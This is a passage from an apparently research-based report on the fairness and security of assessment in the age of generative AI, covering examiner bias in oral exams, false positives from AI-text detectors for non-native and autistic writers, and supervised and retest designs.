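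One objection is that women may talk about mathematics better than they write about it. Breda and Hillion reply that such a difference would have to reverse between subjects, and they tested this in several ways. From 2011 every candidate also took an oral about the ethics of being a civil servant, marked by teachers of the candidate's own subject. Women did better on it, and their advantage was largest when they were applying to teach male-dominated subjects, although the test was the same for everyone. Candidates for physics and chemistry posts took written and oral tests in both sciences, and the women's advantage in the orals was 9 places larger in physics, the more male-dominated of the two.

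These checks make examiner bias the most likely explanation for the pattern across subjects. They are less conclusive about its size in any one subject, since part of the 10 places in mathematics could still reflect real skill. The strictest check covered only 184 candidates, who had each taken two of the exams, and its result was statistically significant only for the 120 in the less male-dominated subjects. The written papers were also not perfectly anonymous, since people in an earlier test correctly guessed a writer's sex from the handwriting 69% of the time. Breda and Hillion think that this would make the measured bias too small, if it had any effect.

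At Sciences Po, a social science university in Paris, women did better than men in the written entrance exam and worse in the oral. *Gender in Oral Admission Exams* (Pavie, Rossignol-Brunet and colleagues, 2024) attributes most of this to what the oral rewarded, such as self-confidence and ease in speaking, and only a little to examiners marking equal performances differently. Men did get higher marks, though, when the jury was all male or when they were the only man among the candidates a jury saw. By contrast, Breda and Hillion found no sign that mathematics examiners favoured their own sex.

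The gap does not make Sciences Po's oral unfair if the school wants students who speak with ease. But if the oral is supposed to measure knowledge of society and politics, confidence is an irrelevant influence on the mark, even when no examiner is prejudiced. Universities replacing essays with orals have this problem more often than they may realise, since few courses teach confidence or claim to.

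A French competitive exam cancelled its oral because of the pandemic and admitted 72 people on their written results, 55 of them women (Fortune, 2020). Critics took this as proof that earlier orals were biased against women, but it could also reflect a strong year for women or an oral that rewarded different skills.

### Ethnicity and language

Evidence on ethnicity comes mainly from British medical exams. *Oral examinations* (Roberts, Sarangi and colleagues, 2000) starts from a 1995 study of the GPs' exam. In that study, British Asian doctors did as well as others, but Asian doctors trained abroad failed the written paper more often, and those who passed it still did proportionately worse in the oral.

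A gap in oral results does not by itself show that examiners are biased. *Performance in the MRCP(UK) Examination 2003–4* (Dewhurst, McManus and colleagues, 2007) found that among British graduates sitting the hospital physicians' exam, white candidates did better in the written papers as well as the clinical exam. In the later dispute about the GPs' clinical skills assessment, one study suggested that racial bias might explain some failures. According to *Performance of ethnic minority versus White doctors in the MRCGP assessment 2016–2021*, a judicial review in 2014 and a subsequent research review found no evidence of discrimination.

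Roberts and colleagues looked for a subtler problem by closely studying how candidates and examiners talked. Differences in how people speak and present themselves can lower a mark even when the examiner is not hostile. For example, a candidate who has learned to give her reasons before her conclusion may seem evasive to an examiner who expects the conclusion first. Second-language speakers also have to understand a spoken question the first time, whereas they can reread a written one.

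Prior practice matters for native speakers too. Wright and Ji note that some students arrive having debated ideas in class for years, and others seldom have. Marion Heron of the University of Surrey told them that departments there had introduced presentations and orals to keep out AI, but "they're not teaching it". Practice can have a large effect. Torab-Miandoab and colleagues report that pass rates rose from 75% to 100% over repeated oral assessments. An oral added in the final term without rehearsals therefore partly measures how much practice students got at school.

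### Anxiety and disability

Many students dread oral exams, and 42 of the 102 studies in that review mention stress. But Davis and Karunathilake found no evidence that orals are more stressful than other exams. Huxham, Campbell and Westwood (2012) randomly assigned 99 biology students to answer the same questions aloud or in writing, and those who spoke got clearly higher marks. Students tended to be more nervous about speaking, but the researchers found no group that speaking put at a disadvantage. The higher marks may be partly due to examiners prompting students, which isn't possible in a written exam. Students who write slowly or have dyslexia may gain the most from speaking.

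Students who stammer have the clearest case that oral exams are unfair. About 1% of adults stammer, or about two students in a course of 200. Hurst (2026), in *In the scramble to AI-proof assessment, fluency isn't competence*, notes that marking schemes often reward "confident delivery" or a "prompt and concise response". An examiner using such a scheme may mistake a silent block for ignorance, or suspect that the student is reading from a hidden script. Extra time is the usual adjustment, but it doesn't remove the block or ease the pressure of performing live. Hurst also opposes excusing these students from oral exams, because that denies them speaking practice and signals low expectations.

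His simplest remedy is to stop marking fluency unless the course teaches public speaking. LSE already tries to separate communication from understanding in this way. The change probably helps second-language speakers too, though it cannot stop fluency from impressing examiners. His other suggestion is a recorded presentation followed by written questions that students answer in their own time. This would help students who stammer, but a chatbot could write both the script and the answers, so the format would lose much of the security that led universities to adopt orals.

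### What safeguards cost

Universities can structure an oral exam much as employers structure an interview. Examiners can still ask follow-up questions, but they need to agree beforehand which prompts they may give and how a prompted answer affects the mark. The emergency medicine board has done this with a scripted interview that awards 25 points, each either earned or not. But a tighter script leaves examiners less room to pursue unexpected answers, which is the reason for examining by conversation.

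The table estimates the cost for an invented course with 200 students and five examiners. Each student has a twenty-minute oral, and the examiner needs ten more minutes for notes and changeover. That half hour costs £25 per student if staff time costs £50 an hour. The safeguards add to this cost.

| Safeguard | What it does | Extra staff time per student | Extra cost per student |
|---|---|---|---|
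| Question bank that takes 40 hours to write | Evens out difficulty and stops early candidates from passing on the questions | 12 minutes | £10 |
| Scoring guide (10 hours) and two hours' training per examiner | Gets examiners to reward the same things | 6 minutes | £5 |
| Recording, with a second marker for one oral in ten | Provides evidence for appeals and reveals examiners who drift | 2.5 minutes | £2 |
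| Second examiner in the room | Checks one person's lapses or prejudices | 30 minutes | £25 |
| Second oral with another examiner and new questions | Covers more of the course and averages out examiners | 30 minutes | £25 |

The first three safeguards bring the total to about 50 minutes or £42 per student, some of which replaces time the lecturer would have spent marking an essay. In later years the question bank needs only topping up. Training examiners is probably worthwhile. Torab-Miandoab and colleagues report that agreement between examiners rose from 0.49 to 0.82 after training or standardisation, and that gaps in marks between racial groups narrowed once exams were standardised. Only 28 of the studies they reviewed mentioned examiner training.

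The last two rows take the same amount of examiner time but differ in reliability. In the intensive care exam, adding a second examiner to a single case raises the projected reliability from .25 to .27, while adding a second case with a different examiner raises it to .40. A department with two examiners available for each student should usually have them examine the student separately, on different cases, and record both conversations so that each examiner's judgement can be checked.

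A cheaper option is to give the second oral only to students near the pass mark, as Hoffman and colleagues suggest for their own exam. If a fifth of students needed one, it would add an average of six minutes, or £5, per student. This works well when the only decision is pass or fail, but when a course awards several grades, many more students are close to a boundary and the saving largely disappears. Some universities will look for savings by having software ask the questions or by examining only a sample of students. Others will use orals only for dissertations, where each student has one long piece of work to discuss.

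## Who is wrongly accused when institutions try to detect AI use?

Oral exams and supervised papers need rooms and staff, so many universities keep the take-home essay and run it through an AI detector. This is much cheaper, but every detector sometimes flags honest work, and some honest writers may be more likely to be flagged than others.

### How a detector scores text

Many early detectors measured how predictable a text was. They used a language model to estimate how likely each word was, given the words before it. Perplexity summarises those estimates. If the model gave every word a probability of one in twelve, the text has a perplexity of 12. Chatbots tend to produce likely words, so their writing usually has low perplexity. According to Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, the detector GPTZero still uses perplexity and how much it varies within a text. Its rival Pangram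 instead uses a neural network trained to tell human and AI writing apart.

Both methods produce a score, and someone has to choose the score above which a text is flagged. Jabarian and Imas (2025), in *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection*, explain that a higher threshold wrongly flags fewer honest writers but misses more AI text. Pangram's default threshold is cautious. In *Large Language Model Turnover Undermines Screening for Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Scientific Writing* (2026), it labelled one of 5,000 human-written abstracts as AI-generated but missed between 27% and 45% of AI-rewritten abstracts, depending on the field.

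A detector's score cannot prove authorship at any threshold, because it measures only how closely a text resembles AI writing. People can write predictable prose, and chatbots can imitate a human style. When Epoch AI gave chatbots five passages by an author and asked for a new piece in the same style, three leading detectors missed 10% to 18% of the results. Accused students also have no evidence to check. Plagiarism software can show the source that an essay copied, but Chambers and Kelley (2026) point out in *The misclassification of autistic writing as AI-generated* that a detector cannot provide such evidence.

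### Does the bias against non-native writers persist?

The best-known evidence of bias comes from *GPT detectors are biased against non-native English writers* (Liang, Yuksekgonul and colleagues, 2023), which tested seven detectors on 91 essays written for TOEFL, the English-proficiency test, and 88 essays by American 13- and 14-year-olds. The TOEFL essays came from a Chinese educational forum. On average the detectors wrongly flagged 61% of the TOEFL essays and about 5% of the American ones. According to Liang's thesis, *Computational Approaches to Understanding Large Language Model Impact on Writing* (2025), 89 of the 91 TOEFL essays were flagged by at least one detector. The detectors flagged far fewer of the TOEFL essays after the researchers used ChatGPT to enrich their vocabulary, so an honest student could lower her risk of being wrongly accused by using ChatGPT.

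The two sets of essays also differed in the writers' ages and the tasks, so writing in a second language may not explain the whole gap. But predictability is a plausible cause. Al Ali, Helcl and Libovický (*Different Time, Different Language*, 2026) measured the same essays with a newer language model and found the TOEFL essays more predictable. Their figures correspond to a perplexity of about 12 for the TOEFL essays and 20 for the American ones.

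They also ran a current commercial detector, Plagramme, on these essays. It flagged 23% of the TOEFL essays and none of the American ones. In 2023, even the best of the seven detectors flagged 48% of the TOEFL essays, but a rate of 23% would still be intolerable in a misconduct process. Plagramme's scores had almost no relation to perplexity, so something else caused the remaining gap. In Czech, the same detector showed no consistent gap between native and non-native writers. Learners of Czech make more errors in word endings, which makes their text less predictable and offsets the effect of a small vocabulary.

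*AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (Isley, Gaebler and Goel, 2026) tested detectors on writing closer to what universities assess. The data came from nearly 7,500 applications to an American master's programme in public policy, each with at least five essays. Applicants wrote about half of the essays before ChatGPT was available, so any flag on those was an error. GPTZero and Pangram wrongly flagged at most 0.3% of these earlier essays, with no sign of a higher rate for international applicants or for those who had taken an English test. This is the best evidence that the disparity can disappear. However, applicants to a selective master's programme probably write better English than many first-year international students.

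Park, Jeong and Kim (2026), in *Style as a Confound*, ran 13 publicly available detectors on academic manuscripts that non-native speakers wrote before ChatGPT's release. Six detectors wrongly flagged more than 88% of the manuscripts as AI-written, while four flagged fewer than 1%. Professional human editing raised some detectors' error rates and lowered others', although the writers and content were the same.

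| Test | Human-written texts | Detectors | Wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liang and colleagues | 91 TOEFL essays | Seven detectors from 2023 | 61% on average |
| Al Ali and colleagues | The same 91 essays | Plagramme | 23% |
| Park and colleagues | Manuscripts by non-native speakers, 2018–2022 | 13 publicly available detectors | 0% to 100% |
| Isley and colleagues | Admissions essays, 2020–2022 | GPTZero and Pangram | 0% to 0.3% |
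| Epoch AI | 495 passages by established writers | GPTZero and Pangram | 0% |
| Epoch AI | The same 495 passages | Originality.ai | 4% |
| Jabarian and Imas | News, blogs, novels and CVs from before 2020 | GPTZero, Originality.ai and Pangram | 0% to 1% |

Some of the low figures make the detectors look better than they are. Jabarian and Imas chose the best threshold for each detector using the same texts that they then tested it on, which a university cannot do. A detector that made no errors in 495 passages could still have a true error rate of up to about 0.6%. None of the recent tests in the table covers Turnitin, the detector used in several of the accusations that students in England and Wales have challenged. According to Chambers and Kelley, Turnitin says there is a significant gap between native and non-native writers only in texts under 300 words.

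How a university interprets a detector's output can matter as much as which detector it buys. GPTZero and Pangram have a "mixed" label for texts they classify as partly AI-written. In Isley and colleagues' data from before ChatGPT, counting "mixed" as a flag raised the share of essays Pangram wrongly flagged from at most 0.1% to between 1.4% and 2.8%. Each applicant wrote several essays, so between 6% and 12% of honest applicants would have had at least one flagged.

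### What a flag is worth

Even a low error rate can produce many false accusations, depending on how many students cheat. As an example with invented figures, suppose a university checks 1,000 essays, of which chatbots wrote 200. The detector catches 180 of the AI essays, but it also wrongly flags 1% of the honest essays by native speakers and 5% of those by non-native speakers.

| Essays | Number | Flagged |
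|---|---|---|
| Written by AI | 200 | 180 |
| Honest, by native speakers | 600 | 6 |
| Honest, by non-native speakers | 200 | 10 |
| Total | 1,000 | 196 |

Sixteen of the 196 flags are wrong, or about 8%. Non-native speakers wrote a quarter of the honest essays but receive ten of the sixteen false accusations.

A misconduct panel that knows only that 8% of flags are wrong would be misled about individual cases. If non-native speakers also submitted a quarter of the AI essays, the detector would flag 141 native speakers, 6 of them honest, and 55 non-native speakers, 10 of them honest. A flag would therefore be wrong about 4% of the time for a native speaker and 18% for a non-native speaker, even with the same software and the same score.

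Flags are less reliable where cheating is rare. Suppose 20 of 1,000 essays are written by AI, and a detector catches 90% of those but wrongly flags about 2% of the honest students' essays. It would flag 18 AI essays and about 20 honest ones, so more than half of its flags would be wrong. If the error rate were 0.1% for all honest students, it would wrongly flag about one.

Vanderbilt University did a similar calculation with Turnitin's stated error rate of about 1%. The university had checked 75,000 papers in a year, which implied roughly 750 false flags if nearly all were honest, and it switched the tool off (Do, *AI detectors and the fairness gap*).

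The risk of a false flag also grows with each essay a student submits. If each essay had an independent 5% chance of being falsely flagged, a student who wrote twenty would have a 64% chance of being flagged at least once. In practice the errors probably aren't independent, because a style that triggers a detector once is likely to do so again. Fewer students would then be falsely flagged than the 64% figure implies, but some would be flagged repeatedly.

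There is less evidence on autistic writers. Chambers and Kelley ran about 60,000 Reddit posts through a detector that OpenAI released in 2019. It flagged 1.9% of posts from forums for autistic people and 1.5% of posts from comparable general forums. The difference remained when the researchers cut the posts to the same length. But they could only guess who was autistic, and the detector is obsolete, so the study needs repeating with a current detector.

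### Help with language

The best current detectors rarely flag text written without AI, so the people now most at risk of wrongful accusation are those who use AI to improve their own writing. In *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity*, Karr, Khvatskii and colleagues (2026) asked a chatbot to improve the prose of academic abstracts from 2013 to 2015 and from 2023 to 2025. GPTZero and Pangram flagged none of the older originals, but GPTZero flagged 38% to 49% of the polished versions and Pangram flagged 64% to 80%.

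Whether these flags are errors depends on the course's rules. If a course forbids AI rewriting, the flag is correct. If it allows help with language, as many courses do, the flag is a false accusation. Students writing in a second language have the most reason to use that help. The researchers asked for better prose, not just corrected grammar, so a student who uses AI only to correct grammar probably runs a smaller risk of being flagged.

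Karr and colleagues also ran the AI rewrites through a "humanizer", a program that disguises AI text, and the two detectors then flagged fewer than 4% of them. Jabarian and Imas found that Pangram still worked against a different humanizer, so the result depends on which detector and humanizer are used. Even so, an honest student who polishes her own essay can be at greater risk of being flagged than a student who cheats and buys an effective humanizer.

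Some detectors' errors favour disadvantaged groups. *BAID* (Basu, Zhang and Raheja, 2025) tested four open-source detectors on more than 200,000 texts and found that they missed more AI writing when it imitated the style of underrepresented groups. This makes students in those groups who cheat less likely to be caught, but it doesn't protect honest students from being accused because of how they write.

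### Human suspicion

Dropping the software does not end false accusations, because teachers and recruiters still have their own suspicions. In the Dutch cover-letter experiment, recruiters identified AI-assisted letters no better than chance. Admissions officers did somewhat better. Isley and colleagues asked five of them to judge up to 100 essays each, half of which GPTZero had classified as AI-written. Given an AI essay and a human one, an officer would find the AI essay more suspicious about 70% of the time.

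That accuracy is too low to justify an accusation. The officers' answers imply that they suspected about 72% of the AI essays and a third of the human ones. At those rates, readers of the 1,000 essays in the invented example would suspect about 143 of the AI essays and 267 of the honest ones, so nearly two-thirds of their suspicions would be wrong.

Officers also gave lower ratings to essays they thought were AI-written, and this held after the researchers accounted for essay quality and whether GPTZero classed the essay as AI. Essays they judged "very likely AI" scored about half a point lower on a six-point scale than those they judged "very likely human". An honest applicant can lose marks this way without being accused.

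In *Generative AI and Perceptual Harms* (2024), Kadoma, Metaxa and Naaman tested whether suspicion of AI use depends on who the writer seems to be. In three online experiments, American adults read press releases attributed to fictional freelancers, whose names and photographs varied, and said whether they suspected AI. People had written all the texts, but the researchers had made half of them wordier to sound like a chatbot.

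Participants suspected 42% of male freelancers and 35% of female freelancers of using AI, and the gap appeared mainly in the wordier texts. They suspected white and Black freelancers about equally, at 40% and 37%. East Asian freelancers drew more suspicion than white ones, 42% against 35%, but the difference was no longer statistically significant once the researchers accounted for writing style. Suspicion itself had a much larger effect. Participants rated their willingness to hire a freelancer at 70 to 80 out of 100 when they did not suspect AI use and at about 40 when they strongly suspected it, whatever the freelancer's sex or ethnicity.

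These were members of the public whom the researchers had prompted to think about AI, so the results may not hold for professional recruiters. They also don't rule out bias in schools, where teachers know their pupils. Chambers and Kelley cite a 2023 survey in which 10% of American teenagers said someone had falsely accused them of using AI, and Black teenagers reported this twice as often as white or Latino teenagers. The survey relied on the teenagers' own accounts and cannot show whether the accusations began with software or a teacher's hunch.

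### Pauses, eye contact and webcams

An interviewer who wants to catch someone reading from a hidden screen will probably look for delayed answers, eyes that drift from the camera, and sentences that sound written. Many autistic people avoid eye contact or need longer to answer, and some prepare their wording because improvising is hard. Chambers and Kelley note that diagnostic guides for autism include formal and repetitive language. The supposed signs of cheating therefore overlap with ordinary autistic behaviour, and to a lesser extent with the effects of nerves or speaking in a second language.

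Research on how often interviewers make this mistake seems to be lacking, and would be hard to do because rejected candidates seldom learn the reason. A student accused of misconduct can at least see the allegation and appeal, but an autistic applicant cannot explain that she looks away to concentrate if an interviewer marks her down without telling her. She could disclose her diagnosis beforehand, but that risks a different prejudice. The interviewer could avoid much of the problem by ignoring eye contact and asking a follow-up question, because the applicant's reply is better evidence of whether she understands her answer.

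Remote-proctoring software automates a similar judgement by flagging recordings for review when, for example, a student looks away or the software can no longer find a face. Yoder-Himes and colleagues (2022) found that the software flagged darker-skinned students more often at an American university, and women with the darkest skin most often. A likely reason is that face detection works less well on dark skin, especially in a dim room.

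Even if a lecturer reviews the recordings and dismisses every mistaken flag, the process would still be unequal. If cheating is equally common in all groups, checking more recordings of darker-skinned students will catch a larger share of the cheats among them. A supplier that says it has fixed the problem should be able to show similar flag rates across skin tones in recent exams, not just better face detection in a laboratory.

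### What happened to accused students

The Office of the Independent Adjudicator (OIA), which handles student complaints in England and Wales, published summaries of four cases about alleged AI misconduct in July 2025. *Catching the wrong students* (Aformeziem, 2026) reports that three of the four cases involved international or second-language students, and that the OIA upheld three of the complaints at least in part.

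In one case, a student writing in a second language told a misconduct panel that they had looked up synonyms on Google. The panel treated this as a confession to paraphrasing with AI. The OIA partly upheld the student's complaint and found that the university had never considered whether Turnitin's detector might be less reliable for non-native speakers. In another case, the university did not show an international student the evidence before the hearing, and it dismissed the student's use of the grammar checker Grammarly without explaining why. The OIA upheld that complaint in full.

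A third student, who is autistic, received a penalty that the university withdrew on reconsideration. The same software had flagged an earlier piece of the student's work, which also turned out to be human-written. The four published cases show how a panel can find a student guilty on a weak score when it doesn't know the score's limits. They cannot show how often this happens, since most accused students never reach the adjudicator.

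Some university policies add to the pressure on students. *What UK university AI policies actually do* (Illingworth, 2026) quotes the University of Liverpool's warning that a student who refuses to declare how they used AI "may be attempting to hide" that the work is not theirs. A student who used no AI has nothing to declare and may be unable to prove it.

### The case for detectors

The best argument for detectors is that an institution that bans them but lets its readers act on hunches may wrong more people. GPTZero and Pangram are far more accurate than the admissions officers in Isley and colleagues' study. Institutions can also use detectors to measure AI use without accusing anyone. According to GPTZero, 56% of the master's applicants in 2025 submitted at least one essay written mainly by AI, although the programme prohibited it and made them sign a declaration. The admissions office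 overhauled its process after seeing the results.

Jabarian and Imas suggest that institutions first decide what rate of false accusations they can accept, then set the detection threshold to stay below it. In their tests, the detector Pangram could keep false flags to 0.5% and still catch nearly all AI text. Universities could also check the false-flag rate separately for second-language writers, since the rate for one group can be much higher than an average of 0.5%.

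The argument that detectors deter cheating is weaker, because there is little evidence for it. Do cites a survey of British undergraduates in which the share who put AI-generated text straight into their assessments rose from 3% in 2024 to 12% in 2026. Detectors didn't prevent this rise, though it might have been steeper without them. Students who know about humanizers have less to fear, so any deterrent probably works mainly on careless students. Detectors may also discourage honest students from writing as well as they can. Illingworth cites survey responses from students who worried that writing well would lead to a false accusation.

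Both Do, who founded an education technology company, and Karr and colleagues say the score is not sufficient proof. They would use it only as a reason to look at drafts and talk to the student. The Markup's *AI Detection Tools Falsely Accuse International Students of Cheating* (2023) describes a lecturer who did this after Turnitin flagged a paper. The student immediately produced drafts and annotated readings, and the lecturer concluded that the software was wrong.

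A conversation like this takes half an hour and causes an honest student some anxiety, which is much better than a hearing. But students in whichever group the detector misreads still face it more often, and it favours students who keep their drafts. It can also go wrong, as it did for the student who mentioned looking up synonyms. The lecturer should share the evidence beforehand and ask about the essay's argument and sources, because a student can answer those questions without knowing why her sentences resemble a chatbot's.

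## Which secure designs keep assessment standardised?

An institution that relies on detectors leaves the work unsupervised and has to infer afterwards who did it. It can avoid that guesswork by watching candidates do at least part of the work, while still using set questions and a fixed marking scale. These designs differ mainly in cost and in how a candidate could still use a chatbot to cheat.

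### The same test under supervision

The simplest way to secure a home test is to add an invigilator, either in a test centre or over a webcam. Campion, Campion and Strah (2025), in *Influence of Proctored Remote Versus Onsite Assessment on Candidate Scores, Assessment Types*, compared the two settings at an American government employer that was filling 19 kinds of professional job between 2019 and 2022. The employer moved its assessments online in 2020 because of the pandemic, brought them back on site in 2021 as restrictions eased, and went online again in 2022 because remote assessment saved candidates travel costs and gave assessors more flexibility. Candidates could not choose their setting. The assessments were taken remotely by 902 candidates and on site by 891.

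All candidates spent an hour on multiple-choice tests that covered judgement in work situations and either verbal skills or job knowledge. They then had 45 minutes to write a memo about a workplace problem, followed by an hour's structured interview. Each remote candidate showed an administrator their driving licence and the room, and the administrator watched that one candidate's face and screen throughout the tests and the memo. The software blocked other windows, and the administrator challenged candidates who looked away.

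After allowing for differences between jobs, Campion and colleagues found that test and memo scores were practically the same online and on site. Interview scores were about 0.2 standard deviations higher online, and 67% of remote candidates passed overall, compared with 62% on site. Interviewers may have made allowances for people on video, which is a good reason to hold all interviews for one post in the same way. The gaps between white candidates and Black or Hispanic candidates did not change. On the ability test, Asian candidates did somewhat worse online relative to white candidates, and women did better relative to men, but with so many comparisons a few such results could be due to chance. Candidates rated both settings equally fair, at just over 4.3 out of 5.

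Equal average scores do not prove that nobody cheated, since noise at home could have lowered some scores while cheating raised others. The data also predate ChatGPT's release, and the researchers did not test predictive validity.

Few providers assign an invigilator to each candidate. If an invigilator's time costs $30 an hour, watching one candidate for an hour and three-quarters costs about $52, while sharing the invigilator among 15 candidates costs $3.50 each. In *Test Security and the Pandemic*, Becker, Liu and Jones (2024), who work for Pearson VUE, a company that delivers exams for other organisations, examined the cheaper arrangement. They analysed more than 3 million people's answers to professional, admissions and IT exams from the first seven months of 2022, and flagged people whose answers, mistakes included, were more than 95% identical to someone else's. They flagged 0.5% of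 candidates in the company's own test centres and 3.5% of remote candidates. Part of the gap arose because different exams used different settings. Among the 33 organisations that used every setting, the average rates were 0.7% in the company's centres and 1.8% for remote candidates.

Such similar answers usually suggest that one hired stand-in sat the exam for several people. The method would miss most people who privately consulted a chatbot, so it gives no estimate of AI cheating.

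Becker and colleagues also followed one exam before and after it went online. From November 2019 to March 2020 they flagged four of about 17,000 attempts, all taken in test centres. Remote sittings began in April, and by June the researchers were flagging a third of them. Someone had also put an illicit study guide containing live questions online, and the rate in centres climbed to nearly 6%. After the exam's owners introduced new question sets and tighter security in August, the rate in centres fell below 1%, but the remote rate stayed between 4% and 10%. Asking everyone the same questions makes scores comparable, but it also makes the questions worth stealing, so a standardised test needs a supply of new questions.

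Some examining bodies have decided that they cannot make remote exams secure enough. ACCA, an accountancy body with more than 500,000 students, has held nearly all its exams in centres since March 2026, except in countries where it has no centres. ACCA's *FAQs on the limited availability of remote exams* attributes the change to concern about security "as technology evolves", without mentioning AI. ACCA's chief executive told the Financial Times that cheating systems were outpacing the safeguards, according to The Decoder's *AI fraud forces world's largest accounting body to end online exams*.

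The LSAT, the American law school entrance test, moved back to test centres in August 2026. Krinsky's *Evolving How We Deliver the LSAT to Increase Test Security* reports that remote candidates were about 40% of the total but accounted for most of the results the organisers held back. Remote candidates were therefore at least one and a half times as likely as other candidates to have a result held. Krinsky does not mention AI, and ABA Journal's *LSAT moves to in-person testing in August after China cheating scandal* links the move to cheating in mainland China the year before. In the UK, the exam boards' joint council (JCQ) allows remote invigilation only in "very exceptional circumstances", according to its *Guidance for centres on remote invigilation*.

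Test centres shift some of the burden to candidates, who may have to travel long distances. PQ magazine's *Remote exams U-turn* mentions a 280-mile round trip for an ACCA exam and a single centre for the whole of Northern Ireland. The LSAT's organisers exempt people who live more than 180 miles from a centre and some disabled candidates, so someone who lives 170 miles away may have to make a 340-mile round trip.

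Exam centres cannot fully prevent cheating with AI. Times Higher Education's *‘Checkmate’ looms for traditional tests amid AI glasses epidemic* (2026) quotes an expert who calls a case in New Zealand "the tip of the iceberg" and warns that banning the technology will not solve the problem. English exam boards are preparing the training on wearable devices that Ofqual demanded, according to Tes' *Exam boards race to train staff to stop cheating using wearable tech* (2026). An invigilator in the room can at least inspect a candidate's glasses, which nobody can do through a webcam.

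### A home test with a supervised retest

An employer with 1,000 applicants that doesn't want to supervise them all can screen them with a home test, then give a supervised verification test, with new questions of the same kind and difficulty, only to the people it is about to hire. A much lower score on the second test suggests that someone or something else produced the home score. But honest people's scores also fall sometimes, so the employer has to know how large a drop can happen by chance.

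Suppose both tests have an average of 50, a standard deviation of 10 and a reliability of .80. The variance of the scores is then 100, of which 20 is luck. The difference between an honest person's two scores includes the luck in both, so its variance is 40 and its standard deviation is 6.3. If the differences follow a bell curve, 5% of honest people will drop by more than 1.645 × 6.3, or 10.4 points. An employer might therefore flag every larger drop and expect a false-alarm rate of 5%.

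That rate would be wrong for the people the employer retests, because they all scored high at home and some of them were lucky on the day. An honest applicant who scored 70 will get 66 on the retest on average (50 + .80 × 20), with a standard deviation of 6, and has a 14% chance of dropping by more than 10.4. The employer can bring the rate back to 5% by comparing the retest with the expected 66 and flagging only scores below 56.1.

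The table shows the results of applying both rules to people who scored 70 at home. One row describes honest applicants from a group with a lower average score, 42, a difference about the size of the average Black–White gap on ability tests.

| Applicant with a home score of 70 | Flagged for a drop of more than 10.4 | Flagged for a retest below 56.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Honest, from a group that averages 50 | 14% | 5% |
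| Honest, from a group that averages 42 | 21% | 8% |
| Cheat with no more ability than a random applicant | 83% | 73% |
| Cheat who would honestly average 60 | 46% | 19% |

The second rule still wrongly flags honest people from the lower-scoring group more often, because a score of 70 is further above that group's average and so probably owes more to luck. Both rules miss many of the more able cheats, who are also less costly to hire.

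The share of flags that are wrong depends on how many of the finalists cheated. In the earlier hiring model, if 3% of applicants copy their answers and the company accepts one in ten, about 17 of the 100 finalists have cheated. The stricter rule would flag about 12 of them and 4 honest finalists, so a quarter of its flags would be wrong. If 20% of applicants cheat, about 74 of the finalists have cheated, and the rule would remove about 54 of them and one honest finalist. The company would then have to work down its list and retest many more people to fill its vacancies.

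An employer that retests its finalists under supervision can rank them on the retest alone and ignore their home scores. Low scorers then miss out on the job without being accused of cheating. Honest applicants whom cheats displaced from the shortlist still lose out, but announcing the retest early helps reduce this problem, because applicants who expect a retest have less to gain from cheating at home.

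Research on verification tests in hiring is scarce, but there are data on how much honest scores change on a retake. Becker and colleagues recorded retakes by 1,385 people who had failed an exam, with both sittings in a test centre before remote testing began. None showed signs of collusion, and their scores rose by an average of 4.9 questions on an exam of about 75, with a standard deviation of 6.0. Because they had failed and presumably studied since, they probably gained more than a job applicant would. But any gain from practice also raises a cheat's retest score, which hides part of the drop that would reveal the cheating.

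The retest is only as secure as its supervision and its questions. If applicants sit it at home over a webcam, it has the same problems as other remote exams. In a centre, retesting 100 finalists in groups of 15 takes only seven sessions.

### Live interviews and work samples

A retest confirms a reasoning score, but employers also want to see people do the work. Structured interviews have the highest average predictive validity of the common methods, at .42. Work samples average .33 and show a much larger Black–White score difference than structured interviews.

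The government employer that Campion and colleagues studied standardised both its memo-writing test and its interview. Every candidate for a given job read the same one-page account of a problem before writing the memo. Two assessors then scored each memo separately on seven dimensions, using a scale that described each level. The interview had 16 set questions about experience, imagined situations and past behaviour. Two interviewers rated each answer separately, then discussed any disagreement until their ratings were within a point of each other.

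Among these candidates the test correlated with the memo at .29 and with the interview at .18, and the memo and interview correlated at .50. If the three parts predicted performance as well as Sackett's averages for an ability test, a work sample and a structured interview, the validity of their average would be:

(.31 + .33 + .42) / √(3 + 2 × (.29 + .18 + .50)) = .48

This is only moderately better than the interview's .42, and the real gain may be smaller, because the employer had already screened out weak candidates, which usually lowers correlations. The three parts took nearly four hours of staff time per candidate, excluding time spent marking the memo. An employer that can use only one should choose the interview, although the memo shows directly whether someone can write, which an interview cannot.

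Planned follow-up questions make either method harder to fake. The insurance company could give every trainee applicant the same short claim file and ask whether to pay. It could then ask everyone which document would change their decision, and what they would do if the customer now said the car had been parked. The assessors would agree beforehand on what a good answer contains. Applicants can adapt to the follow-up questions if they have reasoned through the file, but probably not if they have memorised an answer.

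Follow-ups protect much less over video, because an applicant who gets her first answer from software can get the second the same way, so the protection comes mainly from being in the same room. Applicants may also pass the claim file to friends, so the company needs several versions. These have to be equally hard, or applicants' scores will depend on which file they drew, as the intensive care doctors' scores depended on their patients.

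### A few secure points across a degree

Universities cannot supervise everything a student writes, and they don't need to. The University of Glasgow's *GenAI for Assessment Guidance in Academic Year 2026-27* (2026) divides assessment into two scenarios. In supervised, in-person tasks, students may not use AI unless the instructions allow it. In unsupervised work, which includes most coursework, they may generally use AI if they acknowledge it. The University of Sydney's two-lane model similarly combines a few secure assessments with open coursework.

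Glasgow still lets course co-ordinators restrict AI in particular pieces of unsupervised work. Dawson and colleagues object to restrictions of this kind because markers will rely on a rule nobody can enforce.

A department could get most of the benefit of secure assessment from four well-spaced supervised exams and leave the other modules open. If one exam has a reliability of .70, the Spearman–Brown formula gives .90 for the average of four and .95 for the average of eight. Four exams also cost half as much as eight in rooms and invigilators. The formula assumes that the exams measure the same general ability. If the degree is meant to teach separate skills, such as statistics and archival research, each skill needs its own secure assessment.

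A student who relies on AI can still pass a degree that includes secure exams if the university averages the exam marks with open coursework. Suppose coursework counts for 60% of the degree and secure exams for 40%. A student who learns little but uses a chatbot well might average 75 on the coursework and 20 on the exams. Her overall mark would be 53, a comfortable pass where the pass mark is 40, and the university would certify knowledge she does not have. It can prevent this by requiring students to pass the secure exams separately.

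Such a requirement puts a lot of weight on a few days. A student who is ill or panics needs a resit soon afterwards, and the university should not cap the resit mark, or one bad morning will limit the student's whole degree result. Disabled students, however, have to arrange adjustments for only a few dates, known well in advance. Evidence is lacking on whether marks from such degrees predict later performance better than marks from older degrees, and will be for years, because the first students to take the new degrees have yet to graduate.

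### Vivas on a random sample

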